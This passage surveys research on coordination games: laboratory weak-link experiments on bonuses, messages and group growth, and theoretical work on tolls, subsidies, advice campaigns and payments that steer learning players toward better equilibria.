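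*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) uses a version in which each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7. A player who chooses c when the group's lowest choice is m earns 20 + 20m − 10c cents.

| Your choice | Others' lowest is 7 | Others' lowest is 5 | Others' lowest is 3 | Others' lowest is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 90 | 50 | 10 | −30 |
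| 5 | 70 | 70 | 30 | −10 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A player's best reply is always to match the lowest choice among the others. There are therefore seven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same number, and each player earns between 30 and 90 cents, depending on the equilibrium.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, gave seven groups of 14 to 16 people the same game with every payoff 40 cents higher. From the fourth round on, the lowest choice in every group was 1. Pairs who kept the same partner did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. Weber combined these results with those of later experiments.

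| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round 5 | Lowest choice was 1 in round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The control set explains why group size matters so much. Suppose all n players choose 1 and a planner wants them all to choose 7. If the planner leaves two or more players uncontrolled, none of them will move, because raising one's choice costs money and the others' choices would keep the minimum at 1. The smallest control set therefore has n − 1 members, or 14 in a group of 15, which is the most that a move between two equilibria can need. Moving the group from 7 back to 1 requires controlling only one player, because once that player drops to 1, everyone else has a reason to do the same.

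A larger bonus tied to the group's lowest effort doesn't change these numbers. In Winter's team contracts, a large enough bonus could get one worker to work even if the other shirked, because the project might still succeed. Here one worker's effort alone doesn't raise the minimum, so the worst state remains an equilibrium however large the bonus. In theory, neither such a bonus nor a few controlled players can guarantee that the group leaves it.

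### A small raise works as well as a large one

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested bonuses in 58 "firms", each made up of four students in Cleveland or Barcelona. In each of thirty rounds, every employee chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort and earned

200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort in the firm,

where B is the bonus rate. After each round they saw all four effort levels, without names. For the first ten rounds B was 6, so an employee would earn 240 if everybody worked 40 hours but nothing at all by doing so alone. By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the firms.

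The researchers then raised the bonus in most firms and left it at 6 in the others. If the bonus is B, an employee considering working harder expects to break even when the chance that all three colleagues will do the same is 5/B.

| Bonus in rounds 11 to 20 | Necessary chance that all three join | Average effort, rounds 11 to 15 | Average effort, rounds 16 to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (no raise) | 83% | 14.6 | 8.4 |
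| 8 | 63% | 29.4 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 24.2 | 34.7 |
| 14 | 36% | 26.7 | 25.7 |

Raises of every size increased effort, and the largest did no better than the others. This happened although the odds look poor even at a bonus of 14, since an employee who gives each of three colleagues an even chance of joining puts the chance of all three joining at 12.5 percent. Among the firms that had been stuck at 0, all four employees were working 40 hours by round 20 in 8 of the 14 firms that got a bonus of 8 or 10, and in 7 of the 24 firms that got a bonus of 14. With so few firms, that difference could be due to chance. The article published in 2006 reports the same main findings.

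At full effort, a larger raise leaves the owner with much less profit. The firm's profit is 1,220 with a bonus of 8 but only 260 with a bonus of 14, compared with 100 when the lowest effort is 0.

Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise works mainly as a focal point. All four employees see it at the same moment and know the others have seen it too, so they know when to try again. Some change in pay seems necessary. In the firms where the researchers only paused and announced that the bonus would stay at 6, average effort rose from 9 to 16 hours but fell back to its starting level by round 15.

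### Employees who go first

Every failing firm that got a raise had at least one employee who immediately increased their effort by 20 hours or more. Firms with more of these employees tended to do better. The lowest effort within a firm in round 20 averaged about 16 hours in firms with one such employee and 30 in firms with four, although this relationship just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

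The control set calculation implies that a firm of four needs three people to go first, so one or two should have achieved nothing. It assumes that players switch only when doing so raises their payoff given what the others are doing now, but many of these students looked further ahead. Some employees chose 0 in round 11 along with at least one colleague, so none of them could raise the minimum alone, yet they averaged 11 hours in the next round. Brandts and Cooper also simulated firms using a standard learning model with a few forward-looking players added. Most of the gain in these simulations disappeared one round after the raise, because the employees who had held back at first continued to do so. A turnaround therefore also needs employees who hold back at first to follow once others have gone first.

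It also helps if colleagues can see who has gone first. Brandts and Cooper report from related work that a turnaround is much less likely when employees are shown only the lowest effort in the group.

### When the bonus ends

After round 20, the researchers cut the bonus from 14 to 10 in nine firms and to the original 6 in ten others. The average lowest effort rose in the firms cut to 10. In those cut to 6 it fell sharply, though not all the way to its original level. Eight of these ten firms had a lowest effort above 0 before the cut, and four of the eight kept or regained their level. These four differed from the other four in how people reacted when a colleague slackened. If the others maintained their effort, the colleague returned to the earlier level, but if even one of them slackened too, effort usually kept falling.

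Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with "all-or-none" group-level incentives*, had less success. They let groups fall to the worst equilibrium and then introduced a temporary flat reward or penalty for the whole group. They varied its size and whether it was tied only to the best outcome or to several. All the incentives improved coordination while they were in place, but groups tended to fall back after the incentives ended.

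Both results are consistent with the theory, because high and low effort are equilibria with or without the incentive. Ending the incentive changes behaviour only if players take this as a sign that the others will stop, and one such player is enough to return the group to low effort. A temporary incentive can therefore have a lasting effect, but a manager shouldn't count on it. The firms whose incentive was cut to 10 suggest that a partial cut is safer, though nine firms is a small sample.

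### Asking instead of paying

If a raise works mainly as a signal, a manager might do as well by sending everyone a message. *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005) compared messages with bonuses in 86 firms that also began with ten rounds at a bonus of 6. By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 77 of them. In 76 firms, a student then took over as manager, set a bonus between 6 and 15 in each round, and earned the firm's profit. Some managers could also message their employees, and in some firms the employees could write back. Employees saw only the lowest effort, so they could not lead one another by example.

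| Who could write | Average bonus | Lowest effort, Cleveland | Lowest effort, Barcelona | Manager's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 9.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 183 |
| Manager only | 9.3 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 376 |
| Manager and employees | 9.9 | 28.0 | 16.9 | 446 |

The bonuses were similar, but managers who could write messages earned at least twice as much as those who could not. Messages from the manager alone did little in Barcelona, though only seven firms there tried them. Barcelona managers wrote more negative messages and drew attention to the bonus less often.

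Managers did best with plain messages that asked for a specific effort, pointed out that everyone would gain, and implied that the bonus was good pay. Asking for effort was associated with about 104 more profit in that round, against an average of 315. Raising the bonus by 1 was associated with about 22 less, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. In firms where the lowest effort had just been 0, raises added about 8 to profit, while asking for effort added 39. Promises of a higher bonus next time had no clear effect. Employees helped most by giving the manager advice, such as "Send us some messages," which one employee wrote to a manager who had only set bonuses.

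Managers chose their own words, so part of the apparent effect of good messages may come from the skill of the managers who wrote them. The comparison between firms that could and couldn't use messages is firmer evidence. Messages don't change payoffs, and the manager makes no effort that counts towards the minimum, so communication replaced money here only by changing what employees expected of each other. Leaders can have a similar effect in whole societies.

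### Growing a group that already works

Weber started with a group small enough to succeed and then enlarged it. Only two of 12 students played at first. The others joined on a schedule that everyone knew, almost always one at a time, until all 12 were playing. In nine sessions, everyone knew that the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In three other sessions, the newcomers knew nothing of the group's history. Five more groups started with all 12 players.

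All five groups that started large fell to 1. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached 12 players, three were between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. All three groups with uninformed newcomers were at 1 by the time they had eight players.

Growth works by building the control set gradually. When one person joins 11 players who all choose 7, those 11 are the n − 1 players needed to make 7 the newcomer's best choice. Nobody has to pay or direct the 11, because they already choose 7. But the newcomer has to know what the 11 have been choosing, and the 11 have to trust that the newcomer knows. In each session with uninformed newcomers, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 in their first round.

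Each new member also puts the group's coordination at risk. If a group has a 90 percent chance of staying coordinated after each of ten additions, it has only a 35 percent chance of staying coordinated through all ten. In one session, players came to expect the lowest choice to drop by 1 whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their own choices in advance.

In a separate experiment, Weber had four students act as managers and decide how fast to grow their groups. All four went too fast, and the lowest choice in each group fell. Two of them then started over, grew more slowly, and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Weber cautions that his main experiment doesn't show how to rescue a group that is already large and stuck. The two managers who started over came closest to doing this, since they rebuilt groups that had already failed.

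### From student groups to firms

Real firms have advantages that these groups lacked. The student employees couldn't talk to one another, and no manager could see who was holding the firm back or replace them. Brandts and Cooper deliberately chose a weak-link game as a worst case, and few real firms depend entirely on their least productive employee. Weber started from the observation that large firms often coordinate well, although large laboratory groups almost never do.

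Success rates in firms of four are a poor guide to a department of forty, because the share of groups that reached the best outcome fell from 86 percent with two players to 18 percent with three. The student managers also had an easy message to write, since full effort was clearly best for all the employees. *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2021) studies a harder game, in which two subordinates want different outcomes and know more than their manager.

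Brandts and Cooper cite two studies of real companies. Knez and Simester examined the recovery of Continental Airlines in the mid-1990s, when the company introduced a bonus scheme to improve on-time arrivals. One late flight ties up gates, staff and equipment that other flights need, so punctuality depends on many separate groups of employees. Knez and Simester think it mattered that the scheme covered the whole company, because employees could then expect colleagues elsewhere to try too. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi found something similar on steel production lines, where a breakdown at one point can stop the whole line and improving a single stage helps little. Both cases fit the theory, but neither study tests whether a smaller incentive or a well-written message would have worked as well.

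Field experiments have tested parts of the argument, though not in firms with a history of failure. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* reports experiments with more than 5,000 people. Bonuses improved the teams' performance and also made them want a leader more. When the researchers offered no bonus but encouraged teams to want a leader, performance improved by about as much, which suggests that some of the effect of bonuses can be achieved without money.

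In *The Impact of Team Incentives on Performance in Graduate School*, List and Shah tied rewards to the lowest performer in study groups of three or four graduate students. In two pilot trials with just over 250 students in all, they found evidence that such incentives can affect test scores. However, members of a study group can help their weakest member directly, which the employees in the laboratory could not do.

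## Steering players who adapt over time

In Brandts and Cooper's experiments, some firms kept up their effort after the bonus fell back to its original level, and others did not. A planner who supports a change for months or years has to decide when to stop. The right moment depends on whether the new state is an equilibrium without the support, and on how players adjust to each other's observed choices over time.

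### Tolls that follow the traffic

A road authority wants people to drive only if their trip is worth more than the delays it causes. But it doesn't know what each trip is worth, and it can count cars more easily than it can tell drivers what to do. In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, Sandholm (2002) proposes a toll that changes with traffic and equals the cost of the delay that one more car currently causes all the others.

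Suppose 120 people could use a road on which a trip takes one minute for every driver. Their trips are worth between 0 and 120 minutes of their time, evenly spread. Without a toll, 60 people drive, and each spends 60 minutes on the road. Each driver adds one minute to everybody else's trip, so the authority sets a toll worth u minutes when there are u drivers. It only has to count cars to do this. The time and toll together are then worth 2u minutes, and 40 people drive. The value of all the trips minus the time spent on them rises from 1,800 minutes to 2,400, the highest possible total. If every trip were worth 30 minutes more, the same rule would lead to 50 drivers, again the best number.

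The toll works because it makes each person's gain from a change of plan equal to the gain for the whole group. Any change that benefits the person who makes it therefore raises the group's total. Sandholm assumes only that better-paying options tend to gain users, and that people keep adjusting as long as somebody could do better. For a road network with a fixed number of commuters, he proves that traffic always reaches the best pattern if

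u · c″(u) > −2c′(u)

on every road, where c(u) is the delay with u cars. This excludes roads on which the delay from each extra car shrinks too quickly.

Once traffic has settled at 40 drivers, the authority can fix the toll at 40 and stop adjusting it. Traffic will return to 40 drivers after any disturbance. But the authority can't abolish the toll, because 60 drivers is the only equilibrium without it.

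### Past the tipping point

When people's choices benefit one another, the same rule produces subsidies. Sandholm (2005) analyses this case in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*. In the ten offices, the planner pays each adopter 1 for every other adopter, which equals the amount its adoption adds to their payoffs. An office that adopts alone receives no subsidy, so the old state remains an equilibrium. But a single mistake is now enough to end it. If any office tries the new system and doesn't go back at once, the offices with requirements 1 and 2 are willing to join, and the rest follow.

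Sandholm proves that if players usually choose the action with the highest payoff but occasionally make mistakes, and make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, then in the long run they will spend nearly all their time in the most efficient state. He warns that the time needed to reach that state can grow exponentially with the number of players, though it may be much shorter if they interact mostly with their neighbours.

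A planner who doesn't want to wait can push the group past its tipping point. Suppose that in a large group, a new practice is worth x − 40 to each user when x percent of the group uses it. Every month, a random tenth of the members reconsider their choice. At first nobody uses the practice, so the planner pays users just enough to make it worthwhile. As more members adopt the practice, the payment falls from 40 in the first month to about 6 in the fifth.

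| End of month | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share using the new practice | 10% | 34% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| If payments end now, the share | falls to 0 | falls to 0 | rises to 100% | rises to 100% | rises to 100% |
| Sudden loss that would reverse the change | | | 1 point | 25 points | 48 points |

The unstable point is 40 percent, because smaller shares shrink and larger ones grow. The planner can stop paying after five months, but at that point a bad week could push the share back below 40 percent. Paying for longer would not speed up the change, since members who reconsider now choose the new practice anyway. The planner should stay ready to resume the payments if the share drops below 40 percent. Once everyone uses the practice, the share can fall by up to 60 percentage points and still recover.

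Turnover is a more persistent problem. Suppose 5 percent of members leave each month and their replacements start with the old practice. The share using the new practice then takes six months to pass 40 percent and levels off at 67 percent. If 20 percent leave each month, the share never gets above 33 percent while the planner is paying, and it falls to zero after the payments stop. Once monthly turnover exceeds 15 percent, the planner can't stop paying unless newcomers learn the new practice when they arrive.

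### Advice that only some people follow

A planner might also rely on a publicity campaign that some people follow for a while. In 2009, Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, analysed campaigns that work as follows:

1. The planner recommends an action to every player.
2. Each player independently follows the advice with probability α.
3. The other players settle on whatever is best for them, given what the followers do.
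4. The campaign wears off, and everyone, including the followers, responds to everyone else until the group reaches an equilibrium.

The followers act like a sufficient control set, except that the planner doesn't choose them. Whether they succeed depends heavily on the game.

Small campaigns can work when people share costs. Suppose a hundred commuters can each drive for 1 or share a bus that costs 10. If everyone drives, a lone bus passenger would pay 10, so nobody takes the bus. If a campaign persuades 15 people to take it, anyone else can join them for 10/16, and everybody does. Everyone stays on the bus when the campaign ends, because they now pay only 0.1 each. If the campaign persuades only five people, a sixth would have to pay 10/6, so nobody joins, and the five go back to their cars when the campaign ends.

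For cost sharing among n players on any network of routes, Balcan and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the final equilibrium is at most a constant times

(log n)/α × the lowest possible cost.

The worst equilibrium can cost n times the lowest possible amount. The campaign helps because, on average, a share α of each recommended route's intended users take it. Anyone who takes their recommended route therefore expects to pay at most about 1/α times what they would pay if everyone followed the advice. When the followers go back to choosing routes to minimize their own costs, costs can rise further, but only by a factor of about log n.

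Players who want to match their neighbours switch when more than half of those neighbours choose the alternative. Suppose two departments of 100 people use different software, and each person works with 99 colleagues in their own department and five in the other. The planner recommends the first department's software to everyone. If 40 percent of the second department follow the recommendation, the rest see about 45 users of that software among their 104 contacts and don't switch, and the followers eventually go back. If 60 percent follow it, the rest see about 65 users and switch.

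Balcan and colleagues show that, for any α above one half, a large network almost certainly reaches full agreement if everyone has enough neighbours. People with few neighbours can, by chance, have no followers among them. For any α below one half, the campaign achieves almost nothing in some networks. If the planner can choose the followers, half the players are enough when everyone has an odd number of neighbours, and 23 in 27 are always enough.

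In some games, a group can stay in a worse equilibrium even when almost everyone follows the planner's advice. Suppose each job in a workshop takes one minute on its own machine and 60 minutes on any other, and a job finishes only when its machine has done all its work. Everyone follows the advice to use their own machine except two owners, who have put their jobs on each other's machines. If one of them moved back alone, the two jobs would share a machine and take 61 minutes instead of 60. So neither moves, although swapping machines would save each of them 59 minutes.

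By contrast, *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) finds that reaching a small constant fraction of players is enough for near-optimal results in games where players must jointly meet a set of needs (covering) or stay within a set of limits (packing).

The planner can end a successful campaign only after the non-followers have responded. It may be hard to find a fixed group of people who keep following advice even when it leaves them worse off. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, therefore let every player switch at random between the advice and their own best response for a time, then commit to one of them based on experience. The main results still hold, and the result for players who want to match their neighbours no longer requires them to have many neighbours. Balcan and colleagues also prove that in some cost-sharing games, players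 who look only at the costs they observe, without the extra information that advice gives, can't reach a good state in a reasonable number of steps.

### Players who have no regrets

All these results assume something about how players respond to one another. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume much less. A player's regret after T rounds is the extra payoff they would have earned by choosing the single best action in every round, given what the others did:

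Rᵢ(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(sᵗ),

where sᵗ stands for everyone's choices in round t. A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret per round, Rᵢ(T)/T, falls towards zero. Many learning algorithms guarantee this, often with total regret growing no faster than √T. That would be 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

Players can have no regret and still be stuck in a bad equilibrium. An office that keeps the old system forever has no regret if the other nine do the same, because switching alone would have been worse in every round.

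In the steering problem, the planner watches each round and can pay players but not charge them. The planner knows the game and a limit on the players' regret, but not how they learn. The planner wants average behaviour to approach a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round approaches zero.

A fixed total budget can't guarantee this, however large it is. In Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, two players can coordinate on A or on B, and the planner wants B. To stop A from being an equilibrium in any given round, the planner has to offer more than one half for some combination of choices. The players can choose that combination, take the money and return to A. A budget of 10 pays for fewer than 20 such rounds. Even allowing for an initial period of 100 rounds, the players choose A in all but 120 rounds, no matter how long the game lasts. They have little regret, because A is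 the best choice whenever the other player chooses A.

In the tipping model, five months of payments were enough because members respond to what the others are doing now. Players who merely avoid regret might return to the old state together once the payments end. The planner therefore has to keep some incentive in place, but it can be very small.

Zhang and colleagues give a payment rule for games in which everyone chooses at the same time and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each round, a player receives

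- nothing for choosing anything other than the target action,
- a small bonus α for choosing the target action when everyone else does too,
- 1 + α for choosing it when somebody else does not.

The target action is then better than any other by at least α, whatever the others do. In Skyrms's stag hunt, payoffs go up to 4, so the payments are four times as large. With α at 0.025, a player who hunts stag gets 4.1 whether or not the other helps, compared with 3 for hunting hare. The large payment works like the guarantees of Monderer and Tennenholtz, and costs nothing once everybody cooperates. The bonus is necessary because a guarantee alone can leave two actions equally good, and a no-regret learner might choose either.

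A larger bonus teaches players faster but costs more. For n players whose regret is at most R(T), the theorem sets

α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T,

and T must be large enough that α is at most 1. Both the average payment to each player and the distance between average behaviour and the target are then at most 2√ε. The table applies this to two players whose regret is at most √T.

| Number of rounds | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion |
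| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus α | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.0028 |
| Upper limit on a player's average payment | 0.57 | 0.057 | 0.0057 |
| Upper limit on a player's total payment | 5,700 | 5.7 million | 5.7 billion |

The average payment shrinks even though the total keeps growing. These limits apply to the worst case, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to make them tight. Still, cutting the limit on the average payment to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. That many rounds might be practical for trading software, but not for ten offices that reconsider once a month.

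### When the planner can't see every plan

Many games have several stages, and the planner sees only the moves that players actually make. If the planner also knew what players would have done at stages they never reached, limited payments would still work, and just as fast. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no fixed cap on the payment per round is high enough for every game.

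Their proof uses a stag hunt with n players. In most rounds, one randomly chosen player acts alone and earns 1/2 for choosing hare or 0 for choosing stag. In one round out of n + 1, all the players hunt as a group and choose in turn. Each earns 1 if everyone chooses stag, but if anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends immediately and everyone earns 0.

Suppose everyone is choosing hare. The planner could reward a player for choosing stag alone, but would have to keep paying this reward after everyone had switched. To avoid this, the planner can reward a player only for choosing stag in a group hunt that somebody else then spoils. With n players, each gets to start such a hunt only 1/n as often as they choose alone, so the reward must exceed n/2 times the payoff from a successful hunt, or 50 times that payoff with 100 players.

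Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the length of the game, T, roughly as T^(1/8). But reducing the upper bound on the average payment to a tenth of its value now takes 100 million times as many rounds.

### Rewards on a network

A planner who knows that players respond to their neighbours' current choices can do much better. In *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks* (2018), James Riehl, Pouria Ramazi and Ming Cao show that if a group of such players is in equilibrium in a coordination game and the planner adds rewards for one action, players switch only towards that action. The group then reaches the same new equilibrium whatever order they move in. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) proves similar results for groups that may have more than two actions.

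A larger reward never leads to fewer adopters, so the planner can find the smallest equal reward that works by repeatedly halving the range of possible rewards. For the ten offices, testing whole-number rewards of 4, 2 and 1 is enough to show that the smallest is 2.

When rewards can differ between players, *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2017) gives a method that repeatedly chooses the player who brings in the most adopters per unit of reward. Among the ten offices, paying 3 to the office with requirement 3 also brings in those with requirements 1 and 2. The next payments are 2 to an office with requirement 5 and 2 to one with requirement 6, after which all the others adopt. The total is 7, the same as under the cheapest ranking scheme. In simulations of coordination games on a range of networks, the method came close to the cheapest solution.

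The 2017 paper applies these ideas to players who imitate successful neighbours instead of working out their own best choice. The new equilibrium is still unique if players do best when all their neighbours choose the same action as they do. As with ranked payments, the planner can stop paying the ten offices once they have all adopted.

### Learning how the players learn

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) considers a planner who knows the payoffs but not how players respond to them. The planner first varies the rewards slightly at random and records what happens, then fits a formula for the players' responses to these few observations. The formula must keep the probability of each action between 0 and 1 and move players towards actions with higher current payoffs. The planner uses it to plan a series of rewards, applies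 the first one, observes the result and plans again.

In one simulated stag hunt, stag was the better choice only if the other player was more than two-thirds likely to choose it. The two players started with probabilities of 40 and 30 percent. After four observations, the method steered both to stag, while two other methods of fitting a formula failed. Across 100 starting points, the method's control cost averaged about 50, compared with more than 1,000 for each of the others. The planner could end the rewards once both players were above two-thirds. But the test favoured the method because the simulated players followed a rule that this kind of formula can match exactly, and real people may not follow such a rule.

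Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study a planner who has a list of learning rules the players might be following and only one chance to steer the group. They assume that players' next step depends only on their current behaviour and the current rewards. The planner can succeed if the true rule is on the list, the rules can be told apart early, and enough time then remains to reach the target under the true rule.

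In one test, two simulated players learned to play a stag hunt either slowly or quickly. Success meant coming within 0.01 of the best result after 500 steps.

| Planner's strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost | Success with fast learners | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to what it observes | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

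The strategy for fast learners pays too little to bring most slow learners to the target in time. The strategy for slow learners is safe but costs nearly 50% more than necessary when the players learn fast. The adaptive strategy largely avoids both problems. The success rates may understate how often the planner could have stopped paying, because players who had passed the tipping point but were not yet within 0.01 of the best result would have reached it on their own.

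Huang and colleagues also simulated ten players, some of whom learned more slowly when payments were high, which could earn them more money in total. This is a practical problem with any promise to pay until the group has changed. These players behave like everyone else until the payments are large enough, so small payments can't be used to identify them. A planner who chose test payments carefully could identify nearly all the players' types within 30 steps, whereas random tests took more than 300.

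Later work removes other assumptions. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a planner who doesn't know no-regret learners' payoffs can work them out from how the learners respond to payments, and then steer the learners. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies steering in very large populations when the planner doesn't fully know the rules of the game.

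It may also be possible to steer without paying anyone. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a player who uses their own choices to influence a no-regret learner, without knowing the learner's payoffs at first. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) examines when a player can lead others to any chosen mixture of actions in this way. This kind of steering requires no control over payoffs, but if the chosen mixture isn't an equilibrium, the others will drift away from it when the steering stops.
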